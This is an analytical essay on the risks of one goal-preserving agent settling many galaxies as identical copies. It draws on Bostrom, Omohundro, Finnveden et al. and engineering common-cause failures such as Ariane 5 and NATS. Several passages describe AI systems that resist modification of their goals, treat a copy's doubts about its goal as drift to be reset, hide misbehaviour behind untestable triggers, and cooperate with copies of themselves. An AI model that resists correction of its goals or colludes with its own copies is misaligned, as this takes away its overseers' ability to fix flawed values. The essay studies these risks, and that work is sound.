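# Many copies of one goal-preserving agent as a single point of failure

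## What does it mean for one agent to exist as many separate copies?

Writers on the very long-term future have worried that colonizing space could become a wasteful race. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, so anyone who wants one has a reason to burn whatever fuel is at hand to arrive first. If several contenders reason this way, they will use up much of the resources they are competing for. One proposed solution is to leave the settling to a single agent that sends out copies of itself.

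Suppose an agent settles ten galaxies and puts an identical copy of itself in charge of each. Competing settlers would have to hurry, because a rival could take any galaxy they left for later. Because the copies share one goal, none loses anything if another reaches a galaxy first, so they can travel more slowly and save fuel for better uses.

An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for their expected effect on some goal. People are agents, and a suitable machine would be too. An instance, or copy, is one physically separate running version of the agent, such as the one in charge of a particular galaxy. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Energy and safety are usually only means to other goals, and for many possible agents staying alive is too. For example, an agent whose sole terminal goal was to count grains of sand would protect itself only so that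 it could keep counting. Goal preservation means the measures an agent deliberately takes to keep its terminal goals, and those of its copies, from changing.

The usual name for what the ten copies would form is "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, including who pays tax and who gets which territory. Control over territory stops the race, because nobody can win a galaxy by arriving early if an authority has already decided who owns it.

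Bostrom meant the term "singleton" to be broad. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with quite different goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom (2004) had already argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a singleton could permit novelty and experiment, because it could still intervene if some development turned malignant. The ten-galaxy agent is therefore an extreme case, because it has no variety of goals at the top, and an objection to it need not apply to milder kinds of singleton.

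### One agent or ten?

Bostrom allows that one universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart for any causal contact. The ten galaxies may at first be able to exchange signals, even if these take millions of years to arrive, and later lose contact as the universe expands. A commenter under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum post on the dangers of space settlement, expects the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, to be cut off from everything else in 100 to 150 billion years. By Bostrom's rule, one singleton would then have become several. Yet Bostrom also counts a set of cultures that have converged on the same values as an "agency" in a broad sense, which suggests that the separated copies might still count as one.

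Copies that cannot communicate may still be able to coordinate. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, one contributor imagines two galaxies on a collision course, each run by an AI that must decide which way to dodge. Because the AIs are several million light years apart, they risk behaving like two people on a pavement who keep stepping into each other's path. The proposed solution is that copies who foresaw the problem could each store the same simple "reference mind" and an agreed rule for reducing local data to what the distant copy can also see. Both copies would then run the same mind on the same input and get the same answer without exchanging messages.

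Other ways of counting give other totals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that for software able to duplicate itself and swap memories, it may sometimes be better to count "teleological threads", which are distinguished by their final values rather than by bodies or memories. By that count, copies that share one aim are one agent. Lawyers and philosophers have met the same difficulty in counting present-day AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an AI agent that spawns seventeen instances of itself, and proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This rule does not obviously settle the case of the ten copies, because they have the same terminal desires but observe different skies and will come to hold different beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews David Chalmers's candidates for the individual, which include the underlying model,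 the running instance, and the "thread", a succession of instances that take over a conversation from one another. The settlers are one individual if we count models, but ten if we count physical instances.

Whether the copies count as one agent or many makes no difference to the flaws they share. Under one counting rule, the number of agents goes up when cosmic expansion carries the last of the ten galaxies out of reach of the others. But no copy's goals change when that happens, and any mistake that all ten copies inherited from the original is still in all ten.

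### Identical copies with conflicting aims

Whether the copies get along depends on the form of their goal. An agent-neutral goal gives every agent that holds it the same aim, while an agent-relative goal refers to its holder and so can give different holders different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains these terms, which are Derek Parfit's, with a test from Thomas Nagel, who wrote each reason as a general rule about any person *p* and any act *A*. For example, in the rule that *p* has reason to promote *A* if *A* will make someone happy, the condition after "if" doesn't mention *p*, so the reason is agent-neutral. If the condition were "*A* will make *p*'s friend happy", the reason would be agent-relative. Utilitarianism, on which everyone should promote welfare no matter whose it is, is agent-neutral, and egoism is agent-relative.

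Suppose two of the ten copies are near a gas cloud that only one of them can use. Consider first the case where both are happiness-maximizers with the goal "let there be more happiness". Copy 3 could support five billion happy lives with the gas, and Copy 7 could support eight billion. If they agree on those figures, both prefer that Copy 7 have it. Copy 3 lets Copy 7 take the gas, and would do so even if it then ceased to exist, as long as total happiness was still higher.

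Suppose instead that both are survival-seekers, with the goal "let me survive", and that the gas cloud would keep either of them running for another billion years. Copy 3 now most wants to have the cloud itself, which is the outcome Copy 7 least wants. They may agree to share it if fighting would be worse for them, but they may also fight, even though their goals are worded identically.

Exact copies of an agent in every galaxy would all have the same goal formula, but they would share an aim only if that formula is agent-neutral, meaning that what it aims for doesn't depend on which copy holds it. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) gives the example of two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". They can want opposite things because "my country" refers to a different country for each of them, and their beliefs are no longer identical once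 the country's name replaces the phrase. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) reaches a similar result for cloned machines. If two clones are self-interested and need the same scarce resource, each wants it for itself, and neither is guaranteed to control the other.

Even a selfish agent would have some reason to change its goals before copying itself. A commenter on the post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will pick the two units, since both copies are its own future. But the chooser will also be an egoist, so it will take the one unit for itself. The original therefore does better by its own standard if it first changes its goals so that the chooser will give the two units to the other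 copy.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues more generally that if A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other. He writes about brain emulations, software models of human brains that an owner could copy and delete like any other file. He argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation when it was working best, run a copy for a task of an hour or less, delete it, and start the next task with a fresh copy, whereas emulations that cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape. Shulman thinks that working this way might multiply output severalfold on short tasks.

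Members might accept deletion for different reasons. Some might hold, with Parfit, that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for the sake of their values, as a soldier accepts death for her country. Either way, the group can do things that self-concerned individuals would find terrible. Shulman imagines a first strike that would wipe out an enemy but provoke a retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. The superorganism can rebuild its numbers on new hardware, so for it the loss resembles the deletions of a normal working day.

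An observer could not safely infer an agent-neutral goal from such behaviour. In recent security incidents involving OpenAI models, agents showed a strong tendency to cooperate with other agents like themselves, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) discusses agents that appeared to give up their own chance of success at a task to benefit the group. They may have cared about the others for their own sake, or they may equally have valued them as means, since similar agents are more likely to have the same goals and find it easier to coordinate. The difference would matter in the ten galaxies, because copies that cooperate only as a means can stop when cooperation no longer serves their goals.

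Shulman regards the ability to produce many copies with matching, stable values as the key feature of superorganisms. Each copy works for a short period and is then replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience can change its loyalties. Shulman expects this to make a singleton easier to form, which lowers the danger from unrestrained competition but raises the danger of a singleton with objectionable values. A police force of such copies could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Returning to the saved state removes problems that developed later, but it also restores any flaws that were already there.

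### Kinds of failure

Suppose radiation corrupts the memory of the copy in the fourth galaxy, and it begins to mismanage its stars. The other nine copies keep working. This is a local fault, meaning it arises in one copy from a cause the others don't share, and spare copies protect very well against it.

Spare copies protect much less well against a common-cause failure than against the breakdown of a single unit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". One example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), the rocket carried two inertial reference systems, the units that track its position and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other stood by to take over. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space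 Agency's summary of the inquiry, records that both failed simultaneously. The rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The spare would have helped if only one unit had broken, but it could not protect against an error in the software that both units ran.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system. People usually think of it as a place. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a forum post, considers sending the same AI to every star system, with a central site that would send them all updates on moral theory and newly discovered dangers. It warns that this site would be a single point of failure. The ten-galaxy agent needs no such centre. But *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, points out that a shared cause attacks the benefits of redundancy "by creating a single point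 of failure", however many components there are. For the ten-galaxy agent, that point would be the goals or the design that its copies share.

A value flaw is an error in the agent's terminal goals, so that pursuing them competently produces a bad result. If the builders tried to specify happiness with a formula that rewards only intense pleasure, the copies may fill ten galaxies with minds in blank, unvarying bliss, and every copy will count this as success. A design flaw is an error in how the agent reasons or acts, which makes it fail at its own goals. A copy that rounds very small risks down to zero might run a physics experiment that kills the people it wanted to make happy.

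### The worry in four steps

According to Bostrom, the main risk of creating a singleton is that it might turn out to be bad. A state can turn bad too, but other states can overtake it or take in its emigrants. A bad singleton ruins the whole civilization, because "all the eggs are in one basket." Spreading copies of one agent across ten galaxies would keep an exploding star from destroying them all, but a flaw that every copy inherits may still cause them all to fail.

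1. Every copy has the same terminal goals and the same design as the original.
2. Every copy preserves its goals, and those of any further copies it makes.
3. The original's goals or design may contain a flaw.
4. So if there is a flaw, it is in every galaxy, and it will last.

The first premise is true by construction. In support of the second, Bostrom argues that nearly any agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. This gives the copies a clear motive to preserve their goals, but whether they could do so over such distances is partly a technical question of error correction.

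The original agent's ability to settle ten galaxies is poor evidence that its goals are sound, so it gives little reason to reject the third premise. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, Bostrom argues, an agent could be superb at working out means to its ends and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. This does not rule out convergence on good goals, and *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* takes seriously the related hope that advanced civilizations may converge on moral truths, if there are any.

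The conclusion holds more firmly for value flaws than for design flaws. A goal-preserving agent will not correct a mistaken goal, because judged by that goal nothing is wrong. But if it discovered a flaw in its reasoning, such as rounding small risks down to zero, it would want to correct it. A design flaw that every copy starts with will therefore last only if the copies fail to notice it or cannot fix it. The four steps also do not show that ten different agents, each with its own chance of a flawed goal, would do any better on average.

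## How could goals stay identical across galaxies and billions of years?

The worry that a flaw would last depends on the premise that every copy preserves its goals. The copies would have to want to preserve them and be able to do so through billions of years of hardware faults and new discoveries.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification. An agent that can rewrite its own software can benefit from a better algorithm for the rest of its existence. But a mistake that alters its goals also lasts, and the agent then uses its improved abilities to pursue the wrong goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the same subject, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal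 of burning books, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. By its original standard, the agent is now worse than useless. An agent that foresees such changes will want to state its goals explicitly and protect them before it starts improving itself.

Bostrom thinks that keeping the same final goals matters even more than survival for software that can duplicate itself. A happiness-maximizer that shuts down and leaves an exact duplicate in charge of its galaxy loses almost nothing by its own standard, because the duplicate will keep maximizing happiness. If it survived but stopped caring about happiness, the galaxy's resources would go to other goals. The argument covers only final goals. A copy will change its subgoals all the time, for instance when it learns that one kind of star yields more energy than another.

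Bostrom describes four exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let others verify the change, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might change its goals because others have preferences about what it wants. It might delete part of a large utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Omohundro adds a harsher version of the first exception, which he credits to Shulman, in which an agent could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and revealing that desire.

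Few of these exceptions would apply to the ten-galaxy agent. It has no rivals to reassure or frighten, unless it meets aliens, and a galaxy's resources give it ample storage. The remaining exception is a goal about its own goals, which builders could install on purpose. An agent that wanted to become more compassionate would willingly revise its other goals, so its motive for preserving them depends partly on the goals its builders gave it.

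### Keeping the record intact

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether institutions could pursue fixed values for millions or trillions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The institutions it describes would store whole minds as well as written rules. The Bible, for example, contains too little text for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created. An institution that had stored a mind could run it and ask what it thought about a new dilemma.

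A computer holds such a mind as a long string of bits, and stray radiation sometimes flips one. The simplest defence is to store each bit several times and take a majority vote. Suppose that each stored bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping before the next check, and that the flips are independent. With three copies of a bit, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

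That is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold.

The votes have to be frequent, because flips pile up between them. If each bit has a more realistic 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, a single unprotected bit has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. If a machine keeps three copies of everything and holds a vote every day, resetting any bit that disagrees with the majority, a petabyte of data (8,000 trillion bits) would still pick up about two million errors over that time. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the whole petabyte is about 1 in 10,000.

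Better codes can be as reliable as repeating every bit while using less storage. They add check bits that each depend on many bits of the message. Given some assumptions about the noise, the noisy-channel theorem implies that encoding a sufficiently long message at a constant multiple of its original length can make the chance of error as small as the sender likes. As Finnveden and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't show how to construct the codes, but the best modern ones come close to its limit.

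The copies also have to think, and an early mistake in a long calculation can spoil everything after it. They can guard against this by breaking the calculation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on only the most common answer. The voting step can also fail, but a careful design makes it unlikely that many units fail together. With these safeguards, a calculation that would otherwise take *w* steps takes a number proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from a million steps to a trillion therefore only doubles the hardware needed for each original step.

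All of this assumes that errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues consider that a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances, such as a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once. If the chance of such a strike is 1 in 1,000, no number of copies inside that computer can bring the risk of losing the data below 1 in 1,000.

The proposed answer is to keep copies of everything in many distant places and replace any that an accident destroys. Only a catastrophe that reached all the sites, or a deliberate attack, could then wipe out the record. The ten-galaxy agent would need many sites within each galaxy, because a replacement from a neighbouring galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, and could never arrive once cosmic expansion has separated the galaxies.

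### Change without error

Error correction keeps stored data intact and makes hardware follow its program. It does not prevent changes that the program itself makes while running correctly.

The settlers will have to learn a great deal, and what learning does to their goals depends on their design. If a copy's goals are in a separate file that learning never changes, then protecting the file protects the goals. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AGI is similar, new experiences might sometimes shift its values. Copy 3 might, for example, spend ten million years studying the pleasures of alien animals and slowly come to care more about how intense a pleasure is than about how long it lasts. This could happen without any bit flipping, and the processors that check one another's work would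 get matching results at every step, because they would all run the same calculation on the same evidence.

Even a goal stored in a separate file can fail if the copy stops believing in the things the file mentions. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model of the world at all. The goal is unchanged, but the agent no longer knows which states of the world satisfy it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains.

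De Blanc tests a solution on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions about movement and observations match as closely as possible. In the best translation it found, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the center of the new corridor is split about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

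The corridor example is much simpler than quantum physics, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. The search also started from random values and reached different solutions on different runs, of which de Blanc kept the best of ten. Separated copies that each ran such a search could therefore turn the same old goal into different new ones. They could avoid this by agreeing before departure on the whole procedure, including the starting values, but they would also need to have arrived at the same new physics.

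Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its theory of physics changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, maximizes the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes the builders want in the world, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. Omohundro makes the same point with a chess robot whose goal is to maximize the register that counts its wins, which it can do without playing chess.

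### Resets and supervisors

Finnveden and colleagues accept that goals can drift even when storage is perfect, and most of their remedies use the stored original as a standard. For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. For routine work, it can keep returning each system to a tested state, as Shulman's superorganisms do.

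Some work takes too long to allow resets. A researcher may need years of thought to design a new kind of power station, and a reset would erase that expertise. Finnveden and colleagues propose that copies who have spent much less time on the subject should supervise the researcher and approve every new design. These supervisors may not know whether each decision is the best one, but they could stop a catastrophic one. Tools for reading a system's internal computations would help, because a supervisor could notice a change in the researcher's goals without hearing the argument that caused it.

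Supervisors also need a way to tell drift from learning. One test is to give the less-informed version of the agent a faithful summary of what the better-informed version now wants. If the less-informed version is confident that its successor has broken a rule it never wanted broken, that is evidence of drift. Another test is to show several fresh copies the same evidence, each in a different order. If the order changes their verdict, something other than the evidence is affecting it.

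Behavioural tests could miss a system that behaves badly only when it sees an input the testers cannot produce. The prime factors of a very large number would be such an input, since they are extremely hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever such an unprecedented input appears, or looking inside the system for the intention to misbehave.

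An institution that feared drift enough could also avoid arguments that unsettle its systems, stop doing philosophy, or halt technological change. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection could then last indefinitely, because nobody would reflect on them. Settlers could hardly do this from the start, since they would have to learn how to live in places the original never saw, but they might manage it later, once they had the technology they needed.

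### Can a settler learn and stay the same?

Some critics think the plan contradicts itself. A probe that can found a civilization around an unfamiliar star must be able to write new programs for itself. Error correction compares a program with stored copies, but a newly learned program has no stored copy, so the comparison can show that the probe has changed but not whether the change was good. The critics add that every method of keeping an agent's behaviour on target is a kind of error correction, because it has to detect an effect, compare it with a standard and correct the difference. No such method can correct effects that the agent fails to detect, and a complicated world will produce many of them.

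This objection is sound against anyone who expects error-correcting codes alone to keep goals identical. But the codes preserve a mind, which can judge programs it did not write. After a billion years, the original can still examine its successors, but it must understand them first. If it learns very little, it may miss a subtle change, and if it learns everything they know, the same experience may change it too. Finnveden and colleagues see this danger for their testers, and reply that a few unaffected ones could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. That would work well when a change affects only some testers, but badly against an argument that persuades every copy that hears it, because the copies all think alike.

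The critics also argue that probes with freely changing code would spread faster than probes that stop to check themselves. That would threaten an agent that has competitors, but the ten-galaxy agent has none unless one of its copies strays from the goal or a rival escapes its control.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent. They consider their arguments about storing values and resisting outside disruption solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep the right motives, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are judging what is possible, and they say little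 about whether anyone would choose to create such a society.

Competition from aliens could keep a goal from staying dominant forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson expects even a power that dominated Earth's civilization to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so that "forever just isn't at issue". A billion years would still be long enough for a flawed goal to do enormous damage. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill names AGI-enforced institutions and widespread space settlement among events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects.

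### Preserving a mistake

These protections preserve a bad goal as well as a good one. If the copies set out with the formula that rewards only intense pleasure, all the stored versions match, so the majority vote keeps it. If radiation happened to improve the formula in one memory bank, the next vote would reverse the change. A reset restores the faulty formula, and a supervisor that shares it will approve of the results.

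The copies might even treat the first step toward correcting their goal as a fault. Finnveden and colleagues list doubt about an institution's original principles as one sign that a system may be going wrong. They also suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. The builders would have to include that exception before the copies leave, because afterwards a copy that came to doubt the goal would look to all the others as if it had drifted.

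## Which flaws would every copy share, and which would stay local?

Settling many places protects a civilization best against dangers that strike each place separately. The forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that war, tyranny and bad values are "correlated across different planets", so a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer from them if another planet does. He expects the correlation to be almost complete for an AI with the wrong goals.

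The ten copies have more in common than ordinary settlements do, but they live in different places and will meet different things. How much distance helps them depends on the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example | Does distance protect the other copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction or random hardware error | A star explodes and burns Copy 4's computers | Yes |
| Design flaw with a rare situation as its trigger | All ten copies have mining software that fails near one unusual kind of star, and Copy 2 finds such a star | Only those that never meet the situation |
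| Design flaw with information as its trigger | Copy 6 discovers a theorem that makes the copies' planning software freeze, and the theorem reaches the others | No, once the information arrives |
| Faulty update | Copy 1 sends everyone a better program for controlling stars, and the program contains a mistake | No, if they install it |
| Value flaw | The goal formula rewards only intense pleasure | No, and the flaw needs no trigger |

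Distance protects the copies from most physical dangers. Ord mentions an exception, vacuum collapse, in which a bubble of altered space would expand and destroy everything it reached.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The spare inertial unit on the first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, was in good working order but could not save the rocket. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a program that the rocket did not need in flight.

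Before launch, the program worked out which way was down and which way was north, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let engineers restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that had worked well.

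The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a format that can hold very large values into one with a much lower limit. The engineers knew that seven variables in the software might exceed such limits. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent. They thought those three either could not physically reach the limit or would stay well below it. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

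About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit, running the same software on the same flight, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

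The conversion error would not have destroyed the rocket by itself, but the specification required a unit that detected any such error to report it, store the details and shut down its processor. Lions blames a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random fault, because the spare is almost certainly healthy. On Flight 501, both units shut down under this rule although their hardware was healthy. They could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and the board recommended never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

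Redundancy that protects against one class of fault can be useless against another. Adding more identical inertial units would not have protected Ariane 5 from the conversion error, even with majority votes like those that protect the ten-galaxy agent's memory, because every unit would have produced the same faulty result.

More testing might have found the mistake, but the engineers had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial units. They also simulated the whole flight with software stand-ins for the units. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, and it failed as it had in flight.

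### Flaws that wait for a rare situation

The same conversion had done no harm on Ariane 4, because no Ariane 4 flew fast enough in the first 40 seconds to make it fail. A design flaw can stay in many copies for a long time before one of them meets the situation that exposes it.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives an example from June 2020. After an Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known failure of this type.

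Having three computers did not help that aircraft, because all three were making the same landing. Other A330s were not making that landing, and they kept flying. In this respect, the ten copies are more like a fleet than like three computers in one aircraft. If only Copy 2 ever finds the unusual star, only Copy 2's mining software fails, even though the copies in every galaxy have the same flaw.

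How much this helps depends on how much the copies' experiences differ. Ashmore and colleagues warn that feeding different data to identical software gives only limited independence, since two working sensors on one aircraft measure much the same air. Galaxies differ more than that, but they obey the same physics and contain mostly the same kinds of star. Even a situation that arises in a galaxy only once in a hundred million years will probably occur for every copy over several billion years.

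Copies with the same design are also likely to take up the same projects. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) records that a squadron of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when it crossed the 180th meridian in 2007. The weather was clear, so the pilots could follow tankers back to Hawaii. An F-22 that had stayed at home would have been safe, but the squadron was making the trip together. Similarly, if all ten copies decide that the best use of a galaxy is to build one enormous machine, their engineering software may fail in the same way for all of them.

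Some flaws are triggered by running time alone. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an incoming Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Prokop explains that a rounding error in the battery's clock grew for as long as the software ran. After about 100 hours the clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds, during which a Scud travels some 570 metres. If the ten copies had a clock with a similar fault, all of them would go wrong after running for the same length of time, however different their galaxies were.

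### One input that defeats every copy

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom. NATS had a primary system and a backup in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), both ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

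The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, followed all the rules. The software had to find where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found it in the original plan. But there DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave Britain before it arrived. The primary system disconnected itself to keep bad data away from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

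Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the system usually handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people. The software had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without such a failure. NATS found that six features of the plan had to coincide to cause the failure.

Restarting the system did not help because the plan remained at the front of the queue and stopped the system each time engineers reconnected it. This went on until the manufacturer's engineers worked out, more than four hours after the failure began, that the plan had to be moved out of the way. A copy that returned to a saved state after reading a harmful message would have the same problem if the message was still waiting to be read.

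NATS and the manufacturer told the review panel that the backup was mainly meant to handle failures of hardware and of connections to other systems. Ariane 5 had a second inertial unit for the same reason 27 years earlier. NATS does use dissimilar software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said cost was a major obstacle to using it more widely.

A physical trigger, such as an unusual star, stays in its own galaxy, but the ten copies would have good reason to send one another their discoveries. If Copy 6 found the theorem that freezes planning software, it might freeze before it could tell the others. A discovery that seems useful or interesting at first and does its damage later is more dangerous, because Copy 6 could pass it on first. An automatic relay could also forward a theorem that had already frozen its discoverer, much as the NATS queue kept delivering the same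 flight plan.

*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies to Ord that harmful information needs a recipient as well as a sender. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and some of them would deliberately cut off contact. This reply depends on settlers differing from one another. Identical copies would probably all listen or all refuse, unless their instructions or surroundings gave some of them a reason to stop listening. Cosmic expansion will eventually isolate the copies anyway. After that, no message can carry a newly discovered trigger from one copy to another, though another copy may discover it independently.

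Updates spread in the same way, except that the sender wants every copy to run them. Google had a worldwide outage in June 2025 even though it had released the faulty code one region at a time to expose faults before they reached everyone. Google explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. On 12 June the system copied a policy change with blank fields around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region. Google said it could have caught the fault in testing if it had put the new feature behind a switch that turns features on gradually, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

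The ten copies would have much more time than Google did to catch a mistake, but only if they waited before installing new programs. Suppose Copy 1 installs its new star-control program on the day it sends the program to the others, and discovers a mistake in it a thousand years later. Copy 1's warning will reach each of the others a thousand years after the program does, no matter how far away they are. A copy that installs the program on arrival gets no benefit from the distance, while one that waits two thousand years will receive the warning in time if Copy 1 can still send it.

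### What NASA found in 55 software failures

Ariane 5 and NATS are striking cases, but a larger collection gives a better idea of what software failures are usually like. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. In each, software behaved unexpectedly in a way that programmers, with hindsight, might have written it to avoid. Each also led to a loss of life, a mission, time or revenue, or came dangerously close to a serious loss. Two NASA teams searched for cases over two years and kept all those for which they found credible documents. About nine in ten came from aerospace, and the rest were well-known medical and commercial failures.

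In 47 of the 55 incidents (85 per cent), the software produced wrong output. In the other eight, it stopped or produced nothing. A stopped computer is fairly easy to detect with a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if the computer misses a regular signal. Wrong output is harder to detect, because detecting it requires knowing what the right output would have been. In earlier slides of *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, Prokop (2022) considers using an independent program as a monitor, and then asks what happens if the monitor is wrong.

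Prokop judged that rebooting would have solved the problem in only four of the 55 cases. Three of these were among the eight in which the software had gone silent. The fourth was the Patriot battery, where rebooting would have reset the clock error to zero. Prokop thought that extra code could have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents. This code was often missing because nobody had planned for the situation that arose. Restarting a program does not add the missing code, and a second copy would lack it too.

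Prokop collected 55 incidents but did not count the flights on which everything worked, so these figures cannot show how often software fails. She also did not study how often a backup failed together with the main system, though she suggests that many or even all of the incidents could count as common-cause failures. The categories also involve judgement. Ariane 5 is among the cases of wrong output although its inertial units shut down, which makes sense if the category is based on the false data that reached the main computer.

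The collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about, so it would leave out a program that did the wrong thing for years without anyone realizing.

### Failures that look like success

Ariane 5's failure was obvious because the rocket broke up within seconds of the error, but a shared failure can escape notice, even in aviation. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted until they restarted, and the pilot noticed nothing. Engineers discovered the problem because a weapons test required unusually detailed recordings. By then, dozens of the aircraft were in service.

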